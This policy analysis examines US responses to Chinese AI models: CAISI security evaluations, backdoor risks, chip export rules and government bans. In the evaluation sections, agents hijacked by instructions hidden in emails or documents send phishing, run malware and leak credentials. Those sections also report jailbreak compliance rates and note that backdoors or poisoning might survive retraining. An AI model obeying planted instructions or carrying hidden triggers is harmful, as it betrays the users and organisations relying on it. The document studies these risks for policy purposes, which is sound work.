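When Cotton wrote, Commerce already had evidence on Chinese models from its own CAISI, which had published an evaluation of DeepSeek on September 30, 2025. The evaluation compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. The testers ran downloaded weights rather than using DeepSeek's online service, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. Hosting the models in the United States would therefore not be enough to remove the weaknesses they found.

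The worst result concerned agent hijacking, in which someone hides instructions in an email, web page or document, and an agent that reads them follows them as if they came from its user. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than those built on the American frontier models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' login details.

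The jailbreak figures that the House committees quoted to Airbnb are also for R1-0528. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. Commenting on the evaluation, Lutnick said that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted", so he had publicly accepted much of Cotton's premise ten months before the letter.

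CAISI's later evaluations covered different things, which makes them hard to compare.

| Model | Published | Agent hijacking | Harmful requests | Censorship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | September 2025 | 12 times more likely than US frontier models | Complied with 94% when jailbroken; US models 8% | DeepSeek models repeated four times as many Party narratives as US models |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | No figure | No figure | Agreed with about 26% of Party talking points in Chinese, 7% in English |
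| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | No figure | No figure | No figure |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | July 2026 | No successful hijacking with public attacks | Refused most malicious cyber requests; answered more sensitive biology questions than US models | No figure |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | No figure | Safeguards did not stop offensive cyber tasks | No figure |

CAISI enlarged its set of questions before it tested Kimi K2 Thinking, so that model's censorship score is not comparable with the 2025 DeepSeek result. K2 Thinking was about as censored as R1-0528 when it answered in Chinese, but much less censored in English. An American company that serves Chinese-speaking customers would therefore see a good deal more censorship than one that uses the model only in English.

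CAISI's (2026) evaluation of V4 Pro covers only ability and cost. The security figures people quote about DeepSeek don't describe V4, the model that Microsoft was considering and Lindy adopted.

GLM-5.2 did much better than the older DeepSeek models. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), testers placed malicious instructions in an agent's simulated emails, calendar entries and documents. They used the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks for each combination of model, task and hiding place. None succeeded against GLM-5.2.

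In an earlier article on hijacking, CAISI had recommended adapting evaluations to each system, because new attacks can succeed where developers have fixed the known ones. It therefore added a harder test to the public attacks, using software that searched for attacks tailored to GLM-5.2. The model withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models in the comparison but fewer than the closed American ones.

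GLM-5.2's refusals were less consistent. It refused most of 30 requests with an openly malicious purpose, and jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it refused none of the ten tasks that required it to build a working attack on a known software flaw. The stated purpose of a request seems to have affected its refusals more than the work involved.

The comparison with American models was not quite equal. CAISI tested the closed ones with the filters their developers run around them, but tested GLM-5.2 as bare weights, the form a company would download. That is a fair test of what customers receive, but a host could add its own filters to GLM-5.2 and close some of the gap.

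GLM-5.2's results are also evidence against the House committees' claim that Qwen must share DeepSeek's weaknesses, since Z.ai, which develops GLM-5.2, works under the same Chinese rules as the developers of the other two models. The results more likely differ because some developers put more effort into security and because newer models resist attacks better.

### Weakness is poor evidence of intent

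DeepSeek could have left its models easy to hijack on purpose, and weak security would be easier to deny than a planted trigger. But it would be an odd way for Beijing to gain secret access. Anyone who can get a DeepSeek agent to read an email, including American intelligence agencies, can try to hijack it, and Chinese companies use these models too. CAISI compared how often attacks succeeded, and those rates cannot show why the developer failed to prevent them.

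The Kimi K3 results are even less relevant to Cotton's concern. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) measured how well K3 could carry out cyberattacks. On average, it completed 17 of 32 steps in a simulated attack on a corporate network, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. These figures measure what someone could do to others with K3, not whether K3 would act against the company using it.

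None of the five evaluations reports a search for hidden triggers. In a letter on DeepSeek, seven Republican senators had asked Commerce Secretary Lutnick to "identify and evaluate any potential backdoors" in Chinese open-source models (U.S. Senate, 2025). If CAISI carried out such a search, it has not published the results.

CAISI may know more than it has released. A former State Department official wrote in Just Security that CAISI had tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the results stayed inside Commerce for months while the department's leaders hesitated. In a letter to Lutnick, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on China, complained that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship, although the administration's AI plan had directed it to study both. None of the three 2026 evaluations in the table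 includes a censorship figure, which is consistent with that complaint.

Khanna also listed CAISI's changes of leadership. Collin Burns lost the director's job after four days in April, and his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. CAISI was therefore not well placed to do the difficult audits that Cotton's letter implied someone should attempt.

### The public record on Chinese backdoors

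As of early December 2026, no public report appears to demonstrate a deliberate backdoor in a DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi or GLM model. The closest candidates are the coding experiments by Booz Allen and CrowdStrike, but neither company accused a developer of planting the flaws it found.

The House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China wrote in their fifth finding that Chinese models' behavior can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". According to Bot Mutiny, the evidence for this finding includes the research on less secure code and an assessment of how well Zhipu's newest model builds cyberattacks, neither of which demonstrates a backdoor. The committees received classified briefings and attached a classified annex to their report, so officials may have evidence that the public lacks.

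The lack of a public discovery should carry less weight here than it would for ordinary software. Researchers have had R1's weights since January 2025, and a security company that found a backdoor would become famous, but the tools for finding one are weak. Developers do have a strong commercial reason not to plant one. Published weights are permanent evidence, so a scanner invented in 2028 could expose a trigger planted in 2026, and few foreign customers would then trust any model from that company. Outsiders cannot know whether this risk would outweigh an order from Beijing.

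### Open weights against closed models

Defenders of open models reply, with good reason, that customers can at least inspect and isolate them. Microsoft's scanner needs the weights, so a customer can use it on Qwen but not on Claude or GPT-6, whose developers would have to run it themselves. A downloaded file also stays the same, so test results remain valid for as long as the customer uses it, whereas the developer of a closed model can change it at any time.

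The limits of auditing apply to models from any country. Lohn suggested that Beijing has the same fear about American models, because Chinese officials know that a developer can build its worldview, and possibly a trigger, into a system. He noted that a leak of Anthropic's code had revealed a subroutine for poisoning models meant to copy its product. The subroutine targeted imitators, not customers, but it is an example of an American company deliberately hiding something in a product. Digital Watch's *NSA warns of AI supply chain risks in new cybersecurity guidance* describes National Security Agency advice that treats training data, models and outside services all as possible sources of risk.

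A developer's nationality affects how likely it is to want a backdoor and who could order one. An American company that sabotaged the Department of War would face prosecution, while a Chinese company that did so might be obeying China's National Intelligence Law. Cotton's argument therefore rests mainly on distrust of the developer and its government. The poor state of auditing makes that distrust hard to relieve, but it is not evidence that the distrust is justified.

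Isolating a model on its own server protects some uses better than others. If Airbnb runs Qwen on a server that cannot open outside connections, a hidden instruction to send customers' data to China would fail. Isolation is less effective for a coding model because the code it writes is meant to run elsewhere. A flaw the model inserted into a program could take effect months later on a different machine, possibly one in a weapons system.

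Coding agents add to the difficulty. Jha, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy*, reviewed 142 studies of AI-assisted programming and warned that an agent working without step-by-step approval can put flaws into shared systems before anyone checks them. They also found that most defenses rely on a model's own judgment, which doesn't help if that model is the suspect one. Code is readable in a way that model weights aren't, so a contractor gets more protection from having people and separate tools check every change before it goes into use, although they will miss some flaws.

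## Export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment

The Trump administration did part of what Cotton had asked for on chips. On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring a license before Chinese companies can rent large amounts of advanced American computing power abroad. It added no comparable limits on chipmaking machines. The rule will probably slow the training of new Chinese models, but it will do little to stop American companies from using them, because American hosting companies can run the published weights on their own chips.

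### Training models, running them and making chips

Cotton wanted to keep China from reaching the frontier, which depends mainly on training. A large training run needs thousands of chips working together for weeks or months. The chips constantly exchange results, so they need fast connections to one another.

He also wanted to limit China's capacity to serve customers worldwide, which depends on chips for running finished models. Each customer's request is a separate job, so a company can spread the work over many smaller sites. For example, twenty Nvidia H100 chips, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, have just enough memory to hold one copy of Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes of weights. A company that gains customers can set up more copies elsewhere.

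Limits on chip sales affect both kinds of work within months, but limits on chipmaking machines take years to have much effect because factories can keep using the machines they have. Without new machines, China will find it hard to make more chips or better ones. The most important machines are for lithography, which uses light to print circuit patterns on silicon. The Dutch company ASML is the leading supplier. Chinese production was already tight in late 2026. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) cites an analyst who said that SMIC, China's top chipmaker, was running at 98% of capacity and that buyers such as DeepSeek faced waits of more than a year for the latest chips.

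### The controls in force when Cotton wrote

The U.S. Commerce Department has restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China since October 2022. By July 2026, a seller needed a license to supply advanced AI chips to any company headquartered in China, even for a site outside the country. The U.S. government refused to allow sales of Nvidia's most powerful chips, but in May 2026 it granted licenses for the H200, an older chip.

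Those licenses led to few sales. H200s for China brought in less than 1% of Nvidia's data center revenue in the second quarter, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). Nvidia later stopped shipping them. Beijing, which wants Chinese companies to buy domestic chips, withheld approval for about 600,000 H200s to enter from Hong Kong, so American controls are not the only cause of China's chip shortage.

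Chinese companies could also rent access to chips they could not buy. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers export controls, concluded in 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export, and confirmed that view in 2014. The law firm Wiley explains this history in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore train a model on chips in Malaysia that nobody could lawfully ship to Beijing. A week after Cotton's letter, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the government was mapping these legal rentals because Kimi K3 had drawn attention to them.

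### Cotton's record on smuggling

Cotton's earlier letters to Lutnick were about chips that reached China illegally. In a letter dated October 13, 2025, he asked for an investigation of Megaspeed, a data center company in Singapore (Senator Cotton's office, 2025). He cited press reports of near-empty offices and of a Malaysian data center where American officials had found controlled chips still in their boxes. In another letter later that month, he suggested that Malaysia test software that makes chips harder to divert, and that chips with the software clear customs faster (Senator Cotton's office, 2025).

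Cotton's Chip Security Act would require a way to check where advanced chips are, and exporters would have to report any diversion or tampering. One possible method is timing how long a chip takes to reply to a message from a server in a known place. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If the round trip between a server in Singapore and a chip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip must be within 1,000 kilometers of the server, so it can't be in Shenzhen. This check would not detect renting, because a rented chip stays where its owner said it would be.

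It is unclear how much Cotton's warnings achieved. In November 2026, the Commerce and Justice departments said that Commerce had begun investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and that Nvidia had put the company on its "no sell" list in June 2025, four months before Cotton's letter. But *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (Tang, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Commerce had been late to restrict sales to Megaspeed.

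Democrats were also dissatisfied. Six days before Cotton's July letter, Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, used a power in the export control statute to demand records on what she called the administration's failure to enforce its controls (Senate Banking Committee, *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute*, 2026).

### How the November 2026 rule works

The rule came days after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over his ties to a former head of Megaspeed. Nvidia reinstated Huang on November 23. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. This is an odd thing for a Commerce agency to say about its own rule, and it suggests that Bessent had more influence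 on the rule than Lutnick, the official Cotton had asked.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), covers companies that are headquartered, or whose parent is headquartered, in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, including China. Suppose a Malaysian company wants to buy 5,000 advanced Nvidia chips and rent most of them to a Chinese AI developer.

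1. The seller needs a license to send the chips to Malaysia at all. The same now applies to Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which Commerce considers likely places for diversion. American-owned companies in these countries are exempt if the seller reports the shipments.
2. The seller must investigate its customer, including any direct or indirect Chinese ownership, and the data center must identify its end users.
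3. They must work out how much computing power Chinese companies would get. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Data centers that share work over a network count as one.
4. Above that threshold, the deal needs a license because of who will use the chips, wherever the data center is. BIS decides case by case.
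5. If the Malaysian company starts with local customers and later rents more than the threshold to the Chinese developer, it needs a license at that point.

A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its total processing performance is about 15,840. The threshold equals about 760 H100s.

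Training a leading model on 760 H100s would take too long. Luong estimates that training Alibaba's Qwen3-Max in 2025 took 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations, which would take these chips about 19 months at 40% of their top speed. But the same chips could hold up to 38 copies of Kimi K3 and serve paying customers with them. This may be why SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, thinks Chinese developers may train models at home and run them overseas (summarized in AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis*, 2026).

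The rule took effect on November 19, before the public could comment. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) explains that the "interim final" label lets Commerce skip much of the usual process. Comments are open until January 19, 2027. Data centers that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have until February 17 to get a license or "face future export restrictions".

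The rule also covers chips that Chinese companies design themselves. Foreign factories must presume that certain advanced chips are controlled AI chips, and the rule leaves designers from restricted countries fewer ways to prove otherwise. It also formally repeals the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that officials never enforced.

The rule has several gaps. For example, it exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show people in online shops and on social media. ByteDance needs such systems for TikTok, but it also develops language models, and a data center operator may find it hard to tell which of the two the chips are running.

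The rule also leaves out data centers inside the United States, because delivering chips to Virginia, for example, is not an export. In December, Cotton asked Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to close this gap, according to CBS News' *Cotton presses Bessent to close U.S. data center loophole for Chinese firms* (2026). He wrote that "the location of a data center should not determine" whether the safeguards apply.

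The rule's main changes do not restrict chipmaking equipment. According to a Bloomberg caption published with AFP's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026), the government was considering further curbs on equipment and AI memory chips.

### Bills in Congress and Trump's talks with Xi

The administration could loosen its own rule or grant licenses generously. Laws would be harder to reverse, and Roll Call and Tang describe four proposals.

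| Proposal | Effect | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act (Cotton) | Location checks on advanced chips and reports of diversion | A House committee approved a similar bill 42–0 in March; Senate Republicans agreed to add Cotton's to the annual defense bill |
| Equipment bill (Senator Pete Ricketts) | Allies must match American controls on chipmaking machines, or their companies come under American ones | Senate Republicans agreed to add it to the defense bill |
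| Remote access bill (Representative Michael Lawler) | Extends export controls to renting | Passed the House |
| License review | Lets Congress review licenses for advanced chip sales to China | Under discussion in the Senate in November |

None appears to have become law by early December. The defense bill had stalled in September until after the midterm elections.

The Ricketts bill most closely matches Cotton's request on equipment. American controls alone would leave gaps because some of the machines China needs most come from the Netherlands and Japan. The Dutch government has objected on behalf of ASML.

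The Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia and OpenAI, opposes Cotton's bill, arguing that it would reinforce a perception abroad that American products "cannot be trusted". This objection is awkward for Cotton because he wants foreign customers to build on American technology. Buyers who dislike tracked chips may choose Chinese ones, though buyers worried about losing access to American chips because of a neighbor's smuggling might welcome the tracking.

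Trump's relations with Chinese leader Xi Jinping also affect how strict the controls are. During Xi's state visit to Washington in September, Senate Democrats called for votes on the bills and accused Trump of bargaining the controls away. The White House replied that its controls were the most rigorous in modern history. BIS then issued its rule on the day Trump left for Asia to meet Xi for the third time that year. Trump suggested that day that Lutnick may have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China. The new rule was still in place after the trip, but case-by-case licensing lets Trump offer Xi concessions later.

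### Effects on China's computing capacity

Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm cited by Kok and colleagues, estimates that overseas data centers supply about 30% of the AI computing power available to Chinese companies. If the companies lost all of that overseas supply, a job that used their entire capacity would take about 1.4 times as long (1 ÷ 0.7). They will lose less, because smaller rentals and recommender systems remain legal and BIS may grant some licenses.

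The bigger loss is probably future growth. Before the rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, projected that Chinese companies' overseas capacity would rise from the equivalent of one million H100s at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later.

Early reactions suggest the rule is having an effect. Tencent's president said the rule "sets everyone back in China" and could make a future Hunyuan model take longer to develop. Alibaba's chief executive said the company might scale back its long-term data center target. Bankers paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian site meant to serve ByteDance. AIAIAI.FYI reported that SemiAnalysis had counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers had delayed or canceled since the rule.

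Some of the disruption comes from Nvidia's own restrictions. A week before the rule, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported that Nvidia was already requiring 51% of its cloud partners' business to be non-Chinese. *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (AsiaOne, 2026) reported that Chinese companies had also rushed to rent capacity abroad because they expected new restrictions. They may lose much of that capacity in February unless their hosts get licenses.

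The largest companies can cope best with the rule. *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (Chan, 2026) reported that Alibaba, which designs its own chips, raised its capital spending by 60%, to about $7.6 billion, in the quarter before the rule. An analyst told Kok and colleagues that Moonshot and MiniMax were the most vulnerable because they would have to rent computing power from rivals. The rule may therefore do more to slow Moonshot's Kimi, one of the models that most concerned Cotton, than Alibaba's Qwen, which Airbnb uses.

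Smuggling could offset much of this. SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. At about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the server and cooling, that would be a million chips, roughly as many as the Institute for Progress thought Chinese companies could use abroad. This conversion is rough because newer chips draw more power and do more computation. If the true figure is at least half the estimate, enforcing the old controls matters about as much as closing the rental loophole.

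Enforcement seems to raise the price of smuggled chips. Downing reported that a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips had reached $2.8 million on the black market, although rising demand could also explain the price.

Chinese companies have also found legal substitutes. According to Liu, in *Nvidia’s Desktop Chips Become China’s Fallback for AI Training*, ByteDance and others recently discovered they could train models by connecting large numbers of Nvidia chips made for desktop computers. These chips are worse for training, mainly because they exchange data more slowly, but they give Chinese developers another way to keep training models.

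### The gap in ability

Chinese models may fall as much as nine months behind their competitors, according to *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026). Until November, the gap was narrowing. Luong found that it "narrowed dramatically in 2025", and AFP described the Chinese developers as "creeping ever closer" to their American rivals.

The size of the gap also depends on the task. Kimi K3 came near the best American models in Moonshot's own tests but fell well short of them in the simulated cyberattack that American and British government testers ran.

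The gap in computing power is much larger. According to Luong's figures for 2025, training xAI's Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ operations, about 33 times as many as Qwen3-Max. Critics of export controls can point out that Chinese developers stayed close anyway, partly by finding more efficient methods. Supporters can reply that China might have caught up if it had more chips. Neither side can prove its case from these numbers, because nobody can observe how China would have done without the controls. Spending also explains part of the gap. Four American companies spent at least $350 billion on AI infrastructure and other capital projects in 2025, while one estimate for China's main cloud providers was under $40 billion. Another estimate for China was $98 billion.

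In November 2026, The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* reported that the US government and American AI companies were clamping down on tactics that Chinese developers had long relied on. The "dire future" in the headline was a forecast that may turn out to be right. Developers can still release models they trained before the rule, so the rule's effect on model ability probably won't be visible until well into 2027.

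Even a nine-month gap might not change much for the customers Cotton described. A company that chose a Chinese model because it was "good enough" at a quarter of the price doesn't need the newest abilities. Companies with harder work, such as complex programming, would have more reason to return to American models.

### Distillation

Chip controls do not stop Chinese developers from distilling American models, which means training their own models on the American models' answers. Distillation is common and often legitimate. For example, DeepSeek used its R1 model to train smaller ones with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. American companies object when a rival distills their models in breach of the terms of use, and they have accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing so.

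Distillation saves computing power because the strong model has already done much of the computation. A developer teaching a model to solve hard programming problems by trial and error might have to run hundreds of failed attempts at each one. With distillation, it can start from a solution that works. The American company's chips produce that solution, and the developer abroad receives it as text.

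Developers that use distillation still need chips, both to train a capable base model on ordinary text before it can learn much from a stronger model's answers and to run the finished model for users. If each of the 16 million exchanges that the three developers allegedly collected contained 2,000 tokens, they would total 32 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of the 36 trillion that Luong gives for Qwen3-Max's training. A model trained only to imitate another is also unlikely to overtake it.

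American developers can make distillation harder by checking customers' identities, blocking accounts with suspicious patterns of use and hiding the model's reasoning. The government can threaten sanctions or add companies to the Entity List. These measures were all under way or under discussion at the same time as the chip rule. If Chinese models fall behind in 2027, it will be hard to tell how much of that was due to the chip rule and how much to the crackdown on distillation.

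### The "Two Loops" objection

Luong's paper is named after two feedback loops. In the digital loop, wide use of open models helps developers improve them, which attracts more users. In the physical loop, companies put AI into factories, warehouses and robots. These produce data that no competitor can easily collect, and developers use that data to build better industrial systems. Luong argues that American export controls mainly affect the digital loop, by restricting chips for training frontier models, and are poorly suited to the physical one.

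This is a good objection for small models. A system that checks car doors for scratches does not need to write software or discuss philosophy. A model with 1.5 billion parameters takes up about 3 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, so it can run on an ordinary desktop graphics card. China makes chips that can easily run such a model, so data from its factories would keep accumulating even if the controls on advanced chips worked perfectly.

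The best reply is that running AI, like training it, takes a great deal of computing power. Feith (2026) argued in testimony to the Senate Banking Committee in June 2026 that computing power was likely to be "the decisive factor", because developers need it to train larger models, run experiments and deploy more powerful systems. He said China's best chips were much less capable than America's and falling further behind.

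There was evidence for this by September. Liu reported in *China Weighs Allowing Purchases of New Nvidia Chips by ByteDance, Alibaba* that Chinese companies were straining to find enough computing power for their chatbots and agents. Beijing, which had been urging them to buy domestic chips, signaled that it might let some of them buy a new Nvidia chip for professional computers. Developers also often make small models by distilling a larger one, as DeepSeek did with R1, so a delay in training the large model can delay the smaller ones.

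Feith's argument is stronger for agents and large models, and Luong's for simple industrial systems. The value of the factory data is still uncertain. Luong wrote only that the data "may compound" into advantages that American developers can't easily copy. If it does, the United States would need policies for its own factories and robots, which Cotton's letter did not mention.

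## Bans on Chinese models in government and in private business

By December 2026, the US government had ordered DeepSeek's removal from military, intelligence and civilian systems. It had not adopted the government-wide contractor ban that Cotton proposed to Lutnick, and its existing bans barely affected Kimi, Qwen or GLM. In 2025 and again in July 2026, officials considered much wider restrictions that would have applied to private companies, but backed away both times.

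### The Department of War's ban on DeepSeek

Cotton was right that the Department of War bars its staff and contractors from using DeepSeek, but the ban covers only part of a contractor's business. Congress imposed it in December 2025 in the annual defense policy act. AGORA, a database of AI laws, reproduces the text as *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*.

Section 1532 gave the department 30 days to remove "covered artificial intelligence" from its systems and devices. The term covers AI developed by DeepSeek or its parent company, the Chinese investment firm High Flyer. It also covers AI from any company that High Flyer owns, funds or supports, or in which it holds at least a 20% stake. Contractors may not use such AI "with respect to the performance of a contract" with the department. A company that writes radar software for the Air Force and booking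 software for hotels may therefore use DeepSeek only for the booking software.

Other Chinese models come under a weaker provision. Congress told the secretary to "consider issuing" guidance against AI from companies based in China, among others, if he decides that it poses a risk to national security. Contractors would then have to stop using that AI in their military work too. It is unclear whether he has issued this guidance. Without it, the ban covers an American startup in which High Flyer holds 20% but not Moonshot or Alibaba.

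Some summaries of the act miss this difference and read section 1532 more broadly than its text supports. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes the section as a ban on AI from DeepSeek and High Flyer and also on AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. *AI Supply Chain and Security* (2026), a guide for contractors by the law firm Freshfields, also treats all of these as covered. If they were right, contractors could not use Kimi in military work at all, and Cotton's worry about Cursor would mostly be about enforcing existing law.

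The secretary can waive the ban case by case for research, testing, military operations such as counterterrorism, and "mission critical functions". Another section of the act required the Director of National Intelligence to write guidelines for removing DeepSeek from the intelligence agencies' systems.

Alibaba is on the Pentagon's list of companies that it considers linked to China's military, which had grown to 188 names by June 2026, according to Tech Times' *Pentagon Bans Alibaba, Baidu, BYD From Defense Contracts June 30* (2026). Since June 30, the Pentagon has been unable to contract directly with companies on the list. Alibaba denied having military ties and threatened to sue. *Pentagon Launches Section 805 Website for Defense Industry Guidance* (Edwards, 2026) explains that the ban comes from section 805 of the 2024 defense act, which also allows waivers. The ban does little to limit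 the use of Alibaba's Qwen models, because anyone can download their weights without a contract.

### The order to civilian agencies

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) banned DeepSeek from civilian agencies on July 24, 2026, five days before Cotton wrote, but the public did not learn of the order until October 19. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI From Their Systems* (2026) quotes at length from the order, in which Secretary Markwayne Mullin told agencies to stop buying DeepSeek products immediately and to remove those they had or ask for an exception. So when Cotton urged the administration to extend its prohibitions, it had already extended them to DeepSeek, the Chinese company it distrusted most.

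The order is clearer than section 1532 about derivative models. It covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", so agencies have to find out which models run inside the software they buy. If Microsoft had put its adapted version of DeepSeek V4 into Copilot Cowork, civilian agencies would have needed an exception to use it, even though the model would have run entirely on Microsoft's servers.

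Most of DHS's stated reasons would not apply to that version. DHS wrote that DeepSeek's servers are in China, that Chinese law gives the authorities wide access to private companies' systems, that DeepSeek's service may track users, and that its iPhone app has critical flaws. Its only stated concern about the weights was that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". Like Cotton's sentence about backdoors, this describes a possibility and gives no example.

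Agencies had 60 days from the order's issuance to request an exception from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, a part of DHS. That period, counted from July 24, ended on September 22, four weeks before the order appeared in the Federal Register. The agencies presumably received the order in July, but a software company that learned of it from the Federal Register would have been too late to help its agency customers request an exception.

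The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) reports that the order does not stop private businesses or individuals from using DeepSeek. The order also exempts the agencies' national security systems, which are subject to separate rules.

Some earlier restrictions were less about China than headlines suggested. The US Navy warned its personnel against DeepSeek in January 2025, but later explained that it was applying an existing rule against using public AI services, including ChatGPT, for official work. TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China* describes this episode and the House of Representatives' 2024 ban on Microsoft's Copilot over fears that congressional data would reach unapproved cloud services. The House allowed Copilot in September 2025, after adding data protections.

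State governments also acted early in 2025. One governor's order covered companies working for the state only when they used state equipment or networks, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). Legislators in Georgia and Kansas proposed barring other Chinese models from state devices.

S. 765, a US Senate bill, would require executive agencies to remove DeepSeek. According to Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*, it covers the DeepSeek application and successor applications or services from High Flyer or companies it owns. The bill could therefore miss American products built on DeepSeek's weights, while the DHS order covers such products. The order has made most of the bill unnecessary, although a law would be harder for a later administration to undo.

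### How the government could ban contractors' use

Congress has already banned contractors from using another kind of Chinese technology. Section 889 of the 2019 defense act, passed in August 2018, covered telecommunications equipment from Huawei and ZTE and some Chinese surveillance cameras and radios. From August 2019, agencies could not buy products or services that relied on this equipment. From August 2020, they also could not sign contracts with a company that used it as "a substantial or essential component" of any of its systems, even if the company used it only for private customers. Huawei sued, but a federal judge in Texas dismissed the case in February 2020.

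The agencies that write the Federal Acquisition Regulation turned section 889 into contract clauses, and bidders had to declare whether they used the equipment. A company that knowingly makes a false declaration risks a lawsuit under the False Claims Act, which allows the government to recover three times its losses. Freshfields expects defense contractors and their subcontractors to have to make similar declarations about AI. The Treasury Department's *TREASURY RFO Deviation Part 40* shows that a recent overhaul of the rules merged the telecommunications declarations into a single provision on security prohibitions. Officials could easily add Chinese models to that provision.

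The administration could also act without Congress, through the law that DHS used against DeepSeek. That law, passed in 2018, created the Federal Acquisition Security Council, a group of officials from several departments, including Commerce. Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025) explains how it works:

1. Someone inside or outside the government reports a supplier or product as a possible risk.
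2. The council reviews the evidence and may recommend excluding the supplier or removing its products.
3. DHS decides for civilian agencies, the Department of War for the military, and the Director of National Intelligence for the intelligence agencies.

Three matching orders would cover the whole government. Lutnick could therefore start the process for Moonshot or Alibaba but not finish it. The process is also slow for a market with many developers, because officials have to make a case against each supplier. The first order, in 2025, concerned Acronis AG, a Swiss software company, and the DeepSeek order came the following summer.

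These orders also affect contractors through a clause in their contracts, but it is unclear exactly what they have to stop using. After the Acronis order, the National Law Review wrote that contractors were "left to speculate" about what counted as prohibited "use" and whether they had to report it.

The General Services Administration, which buys software for much of the government, was meanwhile rewriting its terms for buying language models. Contractors had until August 3, 2026 to comment on the draft (Robles, 2026, *GSA’s draft AI procurement rule has improved but needs further reforms*). New terms could help agencies control which models they buy, but Cotton also wanted to control which ones contractors use.

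### An example: a programmer who uses a tool built on Kimi

Suppose a company writes flight software for the Air Force and route-planning software for airlines. One of its programmers uses Cursor with Composer 2, which Anysphere made by training Kimi K2.5 further. An American company hosts the model, so none of the code goes to China.

Section 1532 probably allows her to use Composer 2 even for the Air Force. Moonshot is neither DeepSeek nor High Flyer, so the ban would apply only if High Flyer had a stake in Moonshot or supported it, or if the secretary had issued guidance against Moonshot's models. Under a new contractor ban, whether she could use it would depend on how Congress or the agencies defined a Chinese model and how much of the company's work the ban covered.

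| Definition of a Chinese model | Air Force code | Airline code, if the ban covers only government work | Airline code, if the ban covers the whole company |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Chinese company developed the model | Probably allowed, because Anysphere developed Composer 2 | Allowed | Probably allowed |
| The model includes or derives from Chinese weights | Barred | Allowed | Barred |

Defining a Chinese model by its developer would make a ban easy to evade. An American company could download Kimi, train it briefly and release it under a new name, and a court might then have to decide how much training makes a new model. Defining a Chinese model by its weights would better address Cotton's concern about backdoors, since a backdoor may survive further training.

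But a rule based only on the original weights would also miss some models. DeepSeek published a 70-billion-parameter model that it made by further training Meta's Llama. The original weights were American, but DeepSeek could have hidden something in them during the final training. A careful ban would therefore cover models that a Chinese company had trained at any stage. It would still have to address American models trained on Kimi's output, which contain no Chinese weights but may have picked up some of Kimi's behavior.

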